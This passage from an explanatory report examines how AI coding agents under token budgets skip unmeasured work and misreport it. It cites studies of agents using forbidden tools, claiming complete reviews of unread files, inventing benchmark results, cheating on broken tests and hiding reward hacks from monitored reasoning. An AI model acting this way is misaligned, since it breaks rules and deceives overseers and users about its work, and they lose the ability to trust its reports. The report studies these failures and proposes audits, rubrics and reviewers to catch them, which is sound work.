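Some models clearly responded to the messages or to the repeated failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4% of runs before any pressure and in another 27% right after the first message, which was the mildest. Averaged over the models, 58% of all uses of the forbidden tool came before the second message, so agents often didn't need to believe the shortage was severe to use it. A control group with 12 neutral messages would show how much of the effect comes from asking again, much as the unrelated sentence did in Nabi and colleagues' experiment.

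When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results. Giving the tools harmless-sounding names raised the average rate of use from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warnings about the consequences stayed the same.

### From broken rules to skipped work

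Both experiments are about rules the agent can see. In *PropensityBench*, and in some of Jiang and Tang's tasks, no permitted action could achieve the goal, so the only acceptable outcome was for the agent to give up and explain why. The shop's agent has more options when it is short of tokens, such as writing a shorter page of documentation or leaving a note that the page still needs updating. Neither experiment graded one part of the work and left another ungraded, so we can apply their results to unmeasured quality only by analogy.

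An agent that breaks an explicit rule to finish its task may readily skip a page of documentation. Skipping it also looks harmless, and the models broke the rules more often when the forbidden tool sounded harmless. But the agents that broke the rules had no other way to finish, whereas writing documentation interferes with the shop's repair only if there aren't enough tokens for both.

Skipping verification may link rule-breaking and neglect more closely. If the shop requires a full test run before the agent finishes, skipping it breaks a stated rule, but it also saves tokens and leaves the finished code looking the same. Jiang and Tang write that under a strict time limit or step budget, an agent may have to choose between failing the task and skipping required checks. They don't report separately how often agents skipped them. Cognition's "shortcuts" might have included skipped checks,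 but the company didn't specify. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks it still passed, one model checked about half as much at its lowest effort setting. However, they changed how hard the model worked, not how much budget it thought it had.

Researchers could test the link by giving the shop's agent 100,000 tokens, which is enough for everything, and showing it a countdown. The countdown would be accurate in half of the runs and far too low in the other half. The shop would require one check and only suggest another, each taking about 5,000 tokens. Researchers would then use the logs to see which checks the agent ran. The logs are better evidence than the agent's own explanation, because agents sometimes invent time limits as excuses.

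If the false countdown made the agent skip both checks, believing it was short of tokens would be enough to cause neglect, and stating a rule wouldn't prevent it. If the agent skipped only the suggested check, the rule would have kept it doing the required one. The agent might still be triaging in that case, since skipping an optional check is sensible when tokens are short. To tell triage from substitution, the researchers would also need runs in which the agent expects someone to read the log.

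## Whether the agent says what it left out

An agent that skips the documentation to save tokens may still say so in its report. Showing that agents neglect unmeasured work without disclosing it therefore requires evidence of what they report as well as what they do.

### From false statements to silence

Suppose the agent has fixed the double charge and the shop's tests pass. It read the documentation page and the refund code, but it didn't update the page or try a refund. It could report this in several ways.

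| Kind of report | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | "I fixed the double charge. I did not update the documentation, and I have not tested refunds." |
| Limitation that few will notice | Thirty lines about the changes, then a last line under "Notes": "Docs and refunds may merit another look in future." |
| Misleading summary | "Fixed the double charge after reviewing the documentation and the refund code. All tests pass." |
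| Silence | "Fixed the double charge." |
| False statement | "Fixed the double charge, updated the documentation and tested refunds." |

Everything in the misleading summary is true, but most readers would conclude that the page is up to date and that refunds work. The omission is a failure because the shop asked the agent to report what it did and didn't do. If the shop had asked only for a fix, a one-line reply would be harder to fault.

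### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt described quiet neglect in detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. He found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently failed to do everything it was asked and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a program couldn't easily check the result. Its final message often listed at length what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out or played down what it had skipped.

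In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent for a small research project that reproduced a published result and tested some further ideas. The agent skipped substantial parts and didn't mention it. Another agent ran a script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told Greenblatt that the task was done. When agents did report gaps, they often put them in a limitations section, in wording that didn't make clear that they had simply skipped something.

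This happened more often late in a run. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its 200,000-token context window ran out. In Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, the problem was less severe and tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The pattern resembles the "context anxiety" Cognition saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Greenblatt adds that the model never said in its report that it had rushed.

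When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent often made excuses, such as calling the work a documented limitation, leaving it for the future, or citing time constraints that didn't exist. But if Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said straight away that it hadn't. He also set up the software so that the agent could finish only by printing a sentence declaring that it had gone through a whole checklist. It sometimes printed the sentence without having done so. Greenblatt says this is clearly a lie, although he writes elsewhere that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way.

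He calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it comes mostly from a jumble of habits that did well in training, and doesn't see it as sabotage or the pursuit of a hidden goal.

#### Caveats, forecasts and replies

Greenblatt relies on personal experience, and his usage is unusual. He often runs agents for a long time without supervision, on tasks that are hard to check and close to the limit of what the models can do. He expects the problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary software tasks. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. In many of his examples, he can't be sure whether the agent misbehaved or just wasn't capable enough.

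Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost eliminated. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought it very likely that something similar would persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

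An AI laboratory employee who sometimes describes current models as pretty aligned praised the post but thought it left out some good news. The employee argued that current models don't scheme against their developers or take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions and mostly agreed about the cover-ups, so the two disagreed mainly about how worrying the agents' behavior is. Another commenter reported that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then called the failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking.

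If agents do admit gaps when asked, the shop could learn a lot by asking one follow-up question. But it would have to ask after every job, even when the report gives it no reason to.

### How often reports mislead

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured whether agents say what they left out, using 12 models. Each job required the agent to review a whole set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service. Every set fitted in every model's context window. The researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, then compared the report with the log. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

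The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows how five of the models handled the unread files in their reports.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of those: admitted it | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
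| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Four in five of the incomplete reviews misled the reader, and more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest. The models misled readers in very different ways. Opus 5 either admitted the gap or made a false claim, whereas Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap. A study that counted only false statements would have made Grok look like the most honest model in the table. The figures may also overstate some agents' honesty, because a limitation counted as an admission even if few readers would have noticed it.

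The false reports hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five jobs and designed them to make thorough review difficult, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used Claude Opus as the test subject while developing the jobs, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

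Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of agents' reports from real coding sessions. That figure isn't comparable with Smyth and colleagues' 80%, because it includes reports on finished work and doesn't count omissions. Of the 162 reports with a false or unsupported claim, 100 had more than one. Yang and colleagues also studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had conceded after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some real work. For example, one agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the actual service and then assured the user that the program would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try.

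Such cases took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time, though half took less than six minutes. These figures cover only the errors that users noticed. It would be much less trouble for the shop if the agent were honest about refunds than if the shop found out from a customer.

Errors in agents' final reports can be concentrated in those that claim the work is complete. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record of the work, and all nine claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The record didn't contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. If the pattern holds more widely, users can usually believe an agent that admits a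 gap, but a claim of completion is much weaker evidence.

Developers now track this problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety, include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. OpenAI had already tried to make o3, a 2025 model, produce fewer false claims by giving it impossible tasks in training and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still wrote misleading reports in 94% of the runs with unread files. Those jobs were long but not impossible, so the training may not have covered this kind of omission.

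### Penalising the admission

Punishing an agent for what it admits can teach it to admit less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The grading in this run put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to reward hacking (earning reward through an unintended shortcut) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

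The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the omissions.

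Reasoning isn't the same as a report to the user, so the result doesn't show that the model would have hidden its shortcuts from a customer. But grading final reports could create a similar incentive. If the grader scored the shop's agent lower for writing "I did not test refunds" than for leaving it out, the agent could raise its score by deleting the line without testing refunds. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may already prefer confident reports, though they didn't test this.

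### Intent, habit or mistaken belief

An agent may give a misleading report because it means to deceive, because training has given it a habit of sounding successful, or because it wrongly believes it finished the work. *why do models task game* tried to distinguish between these causes by changing what models believed about who would check their work.

Some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model from OpenAI, look like intentional concealment. It had to fix a large number of errors in some code, and it often bypassed the check instead. When the researchers asked whether the task was fully complete and correct, it acknowledged a problem in its reasoning 92% of the time, but in its answer only 33% of the time. In a guessing game, the model could cheat by reading the secret number from a file. It did so in 50 runs, and in 46 of them it hid the cheating when it had to summarise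 its method for a grader. So Greenblatt's observation that agents admit problems when asked doesn't hold for every model.

The results for DeepSeek v4 Pro are more mixed. Its task was to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to submit the change only if it succeeded. The automatic test for both requirements was broken. In one run, the model met the time limit by changing the chart's appearance, noted that no test would catch this, and submitted the work. When the researchers replayed the run from a late point with a notice that the test was working again, the model no longer cheated. A similar notice that the test was still broken had little effect. The model's belief about whether anyone would check clearly affected its behavior in that run.

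In another run, the computer was overloaded and the measured times varied widely, but none was below 150 milliseconds. The model added a guess of 20 milliseconds for the remaining steps to a measured 129, got 149, and submitted the work. This time, it submitted more often when told that the test was working again (55 of 57 replays) than when it wasn't told (73 of 96). An agent trying to hide a known failure should have submitted less often with the notice, so the model seems to have convinced itself that it had probably succeeded.

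In 38 of 100 replays, the model's description of the change included benchmark results that it had never obtained. The model may have sincerely believed that the chart would load fast enough on a quiet computer, but that doesn't fully excuse reporting it as a measurement.

Habit is the best explanation for many of the other cases. The researchers tested 20 models and consistently found misleading final messages with no plan to mislead in the reasoning before them. Often the reasoning was only a remark that it was time to summarise the work. In one test, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to provide a screenshot but couldn't run the tool that takes one. It made a substitute image, and in 22 of 175 runs it didn't tell the user. The researchers suggest that such messages may be a habit that training has rewarded.

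Reasoning with no sign of a plan is weak evidence that the model had none, because Google's training run shows that a model can stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it. Agents' readiness to confess shows that the information was in their history, but not that the model was taking it into account when it wrote the report. Greenblatt similarly thinks that asking Opus 4.5 for its motives is little better than asking another AI to read the log.

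Forgetfulness doesn't explain the errors well either. An agent that had lost track of its work should sometimes say it skipped something it had actually done, but *AgentSWE* found no such cases. A learned habit of sounding successful would explain why the errors overstate the work done, why the reasoning contains no plan to mislead, and why many agents admit the truth when asked. But some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, go beyond such a habit.

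The shop can tell the agent that someone will read the log. This may deter an agent that is hiding something, but it may do nothing for one that wrongly believes it succeeded.

### Whether a smaller budget changes disclosure

There is little evidence on whether agents are less likely to disclose gaps in their work when they have smaller budgets. Greenblatt writes that agents use a budget as an excuse to stop early. He recommends setting it higher than one would otherwise want, and he avoids suggesting that the agent should hurry. But he describes when agents stop, and doesn't compare how often they disclose gaps under large and small budgets.

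Smyth and colleagues suggest that limited budgets may make overclaiming more tempting, because finishing a long job uses much more of the budget than claiming to have finished it. They didn't vary the budget, so this is a conjecture. They did find that agents mislead even when the whole job fits in the context window. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so honesty may depend little on how much the agent left out.

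A tight budget can lead to more misleading reports even if it doesn't make agents less honest, because they leave more gaps. In an invented example, the shop's agent has a large budget and skips the documentation in 20 of 100 jobs, failing to mention it in 16 of them. With a small budget, it skips the documentation in 60 of 100 jobs and fails to mention it in 42. The share of gaps it hides falls from 80% to 70%, but the shop is misled 42 times instead of 16. A study of budgets should report both the share of gaps hidden and the number of misleading reports. Running Smyth and colleagues' file reviews under a loose and a tight token limit would provide both.

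A tight budget could make an agent more or less likely to say what it left out. OpenAI instructs Codex to report unfinished work when its budget runs out, but Claude models tend to write shorter confirmations at low effort, which leaves less room to list omissions.

An enforced cap can also end the run before the agent writes a report. The shop then gets the files as the agent left them, with no account of what is missing, even if the agent would have given an honest one.

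## Checks and audits

The online shop could respond to missing documentation and unreliable reports by checking more of the work. A human contractor who heard about the extra checks would probably take more care, since poor work could cost them money. A deployed model earns no wage and pays no fines, so if the shop demands a refund for each missing page, the supplier loses money but the model doesn't change.

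A check or penalty can affect the agent in only three ways. The developer can build it into training, the shop can describe it in the agent's instructions, or the shop can use the results to choose a different agent.

| Remedy | Through training | Through instructions | Through the choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Unmeasured work earns a reward in some runs | The agent reads that someone may inspect its work | The shop learns which agent neglects least |
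| Wider grading | More kinds of quality earn a reward | The agent reads the list of criteria | The shop compares agents' scores on the list |
| Reviewer agents | The reviewer's verdict becomes part of the reward | The agent reads the reviewer's comments and revises | The shop compares the faults that reviewers find |

Only the developer controls training, so the shop has to use the other two methods. It can also have the agent make several attempts and keep the best one, which improves the result without changing how the agent behaves.

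### Random audits

An *audit* is a closer inspection of some of the work, covering aspects that the routine check misses. Wang and Huang don't model audits, but it's easy to add them to their formula for the agent's weights. Suppose the developer audits a random share $p$ of training runs and rewards unmeasured work in those runs at a rate $r$. On average, the agent's weight on unmeasured work becomes

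$$\tilde w = (1-\lambda)w + \lambda\,p\,r .$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $w = r = 1$, as in the earlier examples, the weight is 0.2 without audits. Auditing a quarter of the runs adds $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ and so doubles it to 0.4. If returns to effort are $\ln(1+e)$, the agent now sets $1/(1+m) = 0.4/(1+u)$, which gives

$$u = \frac{0.4B - 0.6}{1.4}.$$

With a budget of 10 units, the agent spends about 2.4 on unmeasured work instead of 1. It stops doing that work when the budget falls to 1.5 units, instead of 4. The table shows other audit rates, and its last column compares the principal's total value with the value from the ideal split.

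| Training runs audited | Weight on unmeasured work | Effort on it, budget 10 | Budget at which it vanishes | Share of the principal's loss recovered, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 35% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 89% |
| All | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 | 100% |

The first few audits help the most, because the agent initially does so little unmeasured work that a bit more is very valuable. Auditing a quarter of the runs recovers about two thirds of the loss.

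This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell which runs the developer will audit. If audited tasks had longer instructions, for example, the agent could learn to write documentation only when the instructions are long. The developer can avoid that clue by choosing which runs to audit after the agent has finished, but the agent could still learn a pattern if the developer audited only some types of task.

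The calculation also assumes that auditors reliably recognise neglect and value the work as the principal does. If they gave full credit for missing documentation half the time, auditing a quarter of the runs would have the same effect as auditing an eighth of them perfectly, and effort would rise only to 1.8 units. The agent also has to keep its habits after training, when it works for a shop that may never audit anything.

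A developer could compensate for rare audits by raising the reward at stake in each one, but common training algorithms would cancel part of the increase because they rescale the scores of all attempts at a task to the same spread. Without this rescaling, a fourfold reward in a quarter of the runs would bring the weight to 1.

The shop can't use this arithmetic on a model that has finished training. It could tell the agent that someone will audit one job in four, but the agent might treat that as a certainty or ignore it. Su found no detectable effect from describing incentives in a prompt. In one replayed run, however, a notice that a broken test was working again stopped DeepSeek v4 Pro from cheating. Neither experiment varied the chance of an audit.

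### Rubrics and AI judges

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. An AI judge reads the work and decides which criteria it meets, and the score is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k h_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $h_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the shop could cover the documentation, the agent's tests and the accuracy of its report, which would turn all of them into measured quality.

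Developers already train agents this way. *Orchard* (2026) includes a rubric for coding agents that puts 85% of its weight on how well the agent tests its own work. One criterion is whether the agent's tests would fail if the fix were wrong. The judge's scores rose during training, but they were also the reward, so the agent may have learned to test better or merely to get higher scores from the judge.

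*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Judges may favour long answers, flattery or work that claims to be good, and training can raise the score by exploiting those biases. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that gave high scores to responses that claimed to be correct. Regrading them with instructions not to reward bare claims lowered the scores, and also removing credit when the judge couldn't quote supporting text lowered them only slightly further. A judge for the shop would need similar instructions, or an agent might earn credit for writing "I updated the documentation" without updating the page.

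#### Better judges and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with rubrics improves answers or only raises their scores. They trained a small, older Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker or a stronger judge. A panel of three leading models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

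At each checkpoint, the researchers examined the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or matched only its general topic, and they inferred statements that the answer didn't contain.

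A stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, panel judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

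The rubrics may explain this result, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation, and they trained only once per setup. It is still plausible, because listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A criterion such as "the page explains refunds" has the same weakness, so the shop would also need one that fails any page that the code contradicts.

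#### Criteria that crowd out others

Even qualities that a rubric covers can decline. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tracked groups of criteria while training another small Qwen model. On chat tasks, the total score kept rising while the scores for conciseness fell.

If a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria about content and one about brevity, an agent that meets two more content criteria by padding its answer, but fails on brevity as a result, gains a ninth of the total score. If content and brevity each counted for half, the same change would lose it three-eighths of the total. Xia and colleagues used a version of this equal weighting, comparing attempts separately on each aspect of quality, putting the results on a common scale and averaging them with equal weights.

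They also tried the method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random part of the rubric each time it calculates a reward. The table gives average scores late in training.

| Training reward | Chat | Science questions with fixed answers | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Full rubric | 67.4 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric with a random 50% of criteria dropped | 69.5 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
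| Equal weight for each aspect | 72.5 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The science result is the most reassuring, because a model can't get a fixed answer right by impressing a judge. Equal weighting helped least on medical conversations, where the training rubrics were already the most balanced.

Of these experiments, the one that drops criteria at random is closest to a random audit, since no particular criterion is certain to be used. But every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, so the method doesn't raise the average weight on neglected work as an audit would. The experiment does suggest that developers can grade a random part of the work each time without spoiling the training.

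#### Checking the process as well as the result

*The Verification Horizon* reports a larger improvement from combining checks. The Qwen Team screened out practice tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests, and monitored how the agent reached its solutions. These measures cut the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved by cheating from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. This is good evidence that wider checks can improve the real work, although these checks targeted cheating rather than neglect.

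The Qwen Team expects any fixed check to lose its value as agents improve, so developers would have to keep renewing it. The team adds that AI judges cover more than tests do but are easier to game, and that human experts are too expensive to use at scale.

When ordinary code can check a criterion, it may be better than an AI judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people assessed whether agents had completed each of 120 computer tasks. An AI judge agreed with them on 95 tasks, and a coded check agreed with them on 113. The judge had to infer what had happened from partial evidence on the screen, while the code could read the application's exact state. A script could confirm that the shop's documentation page has changed, and a judge or a person could then decide whether the new text is good.

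### The best of four attempts

A check on finished work can be useful even if the agent never learns from it, because it can be used to pick the best of several attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compares this kind of selection with other ways of improving code, allowing each the same number of model calls. The equal limit matters because a reviewer or an extra round of revision uses calls that could have gone to another attempt.

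In the best-of-four method, a model wrote four solutions. The software discarded those that failed the example tests in the prompt, then ranked the rest by the problems code scanners found in them. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.5 with up to four calls per task.

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score out of 5 | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
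| Single attempt | 21.4 | 4.30 | 58.5% |
| Instructions to write high-quality code, best of four | 20.0 | 4.42 | 55.1% |
| Reviewer agent | 17.8 | 4.47 | 60.6% |
| Revision after scanner findings | 7.8 | 4.53 | 61.5% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 60.5% |

The issue count favours any method that uses the scanners, so the other measures are a fairer test. Kadam used four such measures on four models, for 16 comparisons. The reviewer agent clearly beat best-of-four in three of them and clearly lost in four, and the rest showed no clear difference. The quality instructions won none and lost nine. With a single call, they increased maintainability issues on all four models.

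Reinforcement learning and revising code after scanner findings both mostly improved what the scanners measured. Revision roughly halved the number of issues compared with best-of-four, but the judge rated the revised code lower for every model. Reinforcement learning cut issues in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model's code from 19.2 to 12.9 per 1,000 lines and left the judge's score almost unchanged.

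Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on that Gemma model. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, which is about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. But human raters saw no clear difference between best-of-n and the other main methods, and on some older tests, drawing more samples made the chosen code less likely to be correct.

The shop can't assume that a more capable agent makes security checks unnecessary. Across 13 models, those that solved more programming problems also wrote more maintainable and secure code, though not faster code. But on realistic repository tasks, the leading models' pass rates were still 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests.

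#### Where to spend a fixed budget

For small tasks, these results favour using spare budget for more attempts and a low-compute automatic ranking before adding a reviewer. The case is weaker when tokens are the limit, because Kadam matched the number of calls rather than tokens, and the methods that revise their work often stopped early, using about 60% of their allowance on average.

Running several attempts also helps only if the budget covers them all. Suppose the shop's agent needs 40,000 tokens for the repair and 10,000 for the documentation. A budget of 200,000 tokens covers four full attempts. If the budget is 60,000, splitting it four ways gives each attempt 15,000, which is too few for the repair, so every attempt fails. The shop should set aside enough tokens for one complete attempt before considering a second.

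The ranking criteria also have to include what the shop wants, and at least one attempt has to contain it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of including a good documentation page, and the attempts are independent, four attempts give a 76% chance of at least one. If the chance is only 2% per attempt, four attempts give just 8%, and a specific instruction is a much better use of tokens. Kadam's instructions named a general kind of quality rather than a particular page to update. Agents in Mehta's experiment nearly always produced documentation when a detailed specification required it.

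### Reviewer agents

A *reviewer agent* inspects another agent's work and reports what is wrong with it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that demand for reviewer agents has grown because agents write code faster than people can check it. OpenAI, where Trębacz works, has its own model review every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

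Anthropic runs its Code Review system on nearly all of its pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. According to a summary on daily.dev, the system found problems in 84% of large pull requests, 7.5 on average, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system evidently catches a lot that busy colleagues overlook. But engineers can only mark the findings they see, so it could still miss many faults despite the low error rate.

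In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) reports that reviewers with access to the whole repository do much better than those that see only the changed lines. Access to the whole repository should matter even more for neglected work. If the shop's agent never touches the documentation page, a reviewer that reads only the changes won't see the page and so can't criticise it.

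#### Persuasive write-ups

A reviewer may also believe the agent's account of its work. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that reviewers often told his agents they were greatly overselling their results. But some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated and exaggerated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had accomplished more. If the shop used such a reviewer to choose between attempts, it might pick the one that exaggerated most.

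An agent's claims can be wrong even when they sound routine. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents in a working system said they had applied, and four failed the check. The sample is tiny, but a reviewer that started from the agents' list of completed fixes would have started with four wrong entries.

Greenblatt found that reviews were less critical when the working agent started the reviewer itself and wrote its instructions. Reviews improved when he told reviewers to distrust existing write-ups and named the kinds of cheating to look for. These are one user's observations, not a controlled comparison, but the advice is easy to follow. The shop could write the reviewer's instructions itself and give it the original request and the finished files. The reviewer would list what was missing before it saw the agent's report, then compare its list with the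 report.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by having the reviewer run its own checks. The system extracts claims from a finished run, works out what would have to be true for them to hold, tests it and keeps the evidence. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best judge that only gave scores. It also raised a working agent's success rate on three benchmarks. In one case, it produced a test showing that a program had earned the benchmark's reward despite violating a condition in the task description.

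A separate reviewer may not be independent. OpenAI's reviewer and the agent that writes the code are the same Codex model, according to Trębacz, so they may miss the same mistakes. Separate instructions can stop one agent from persuading the other, but they can't supply knowledge that both lack.

When a check finds a gap, the agent may make excuses instead of filling it, as Greenblatt's agents did. He often found it helpful to have another agent identify the missing work and give it to a new worker. But a very thorough exit checklist made Claude Opus 4.6 less productive overall because the model spent too long on unhelpful steps.

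### What checking costs

A tighter budget saves money only if the extra checks and repairs cost less than the tokens saved. Anthropic's reviews average $15 to $25 each and take about 20 minutes, according to daily.dev. If a lower cap saved the shop a hypothetical $3 per fix, a $20 review of every fix would cost nearly seven times the saving, and reviewing just 15% of fixes would cancel it out. Anthropic charges for each review, so reviewing a pull request after each of five updates would cost about $100.

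Simpler checks are much cheaper. Running a script to flag every fix that leaves the documentation page unchanged costs almost nothing. At $60 an hour, five minutes of a programmer's time to read the page costs $5. The shop could run the script on every fix and have a programmer read a random sample of the pages that changed.

Repairs can cost more than a small budget saves, even if checking is free. In the earlier invented example, the agent skips the documentation in 20 of 100 jobs with a large budget and in 60 of 100 with a small one. If writing each missing page afterwards costs $10, the small budget saves $300 in tokens but adds $400 in repairs. The shop could decide to do without some of the pages, but only if it knows they are missing.

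The shop doesn't need to audit at the same rate forever. Unannounced audits don't change a deployed agent's behaviour, so they are useful only for catching faults and learning about the agent and its cap. Reading the documentation for 50 random fixes under each of the two caps would cost $500, at $5 per fix, and would let the shop estimate the 40-point difference to within about 18 points. The shop could then raise the cap, change the instructions or try another agent. It would have to repeat the audit when the supplier changed the model or its default settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

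## Budget and payment terms that protect unmeasured quality

Audits find missing work after the agent has handed in the result, but better budget and payment terms could make missing work less likely. *Budget terms* set how many tokens an agent gets and what it should do as they run out. They are applied through the model's instructions or the software that runs it. *Payment terms* set what a company earns for the work. A deployed model earns nothing, so payment terms can bind only the *supplier*, which sells access to the model, or the *deployer*, which runs the agent. The online shop might run the agent itself or hire a maintenance company that does so for many customers. If the maintenance company loses money when documentation is missing, it can switch models, raise the token cap or rewrite the instructions.

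### Sizing the cap from measured use

Anthropic suggests a way to size its task budgets, which are advisory and include a countdown. The customer first runs a representative sample of tasks without a budget and records the total tokens each one uses. The first budget to test is the 99th percentile of those totals, the amount that all but one task in a hundred stay under. The customer then tries higher and lower values.

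Suppose the shop's median fix takes 60,000 tokens and the 99th percentile is 250,000. With a budget of 250,000 tokens, the documentation and the repair would hardly ever compete for tokens. A budget that large saves almost nothing on a typical fix, but enforcing it as a cap would still stop a runaway agent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports that in late 2025 two agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. Even a very loose cap would have prevented that bill.

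The 99th percentile is hard to measure. In a sample of 100 tasks, there is a 37% chance that none reaches the true 99th percentile, and the shop would need about 300 tasks to reduce that chance to 5%. Programmers' estimates of a bug's difficulty don't help much either. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need, and found that 6.7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

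A cap based on sampled runs can also be too low to cover unmeasured work. If the agent skipped the documentation in most of those runs, their totals leave out the tokens needed to write it. Runs on issues the agent can't solve inflate the figure, because models generally used more tokens on issues that they all failed than on issues that they all solved. The shop should therefore base its cap on runs that a reviewer has found complete.

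Anthropic gives no figures on how well its starting point works. A generous cap also removes only the budget shortage, so it won't help with an agent that ignores ungraded work at any budget. Smyth and colleagues' agents did something similar when they left files unread that fit in their context windows.

### A countdown that the agent can see

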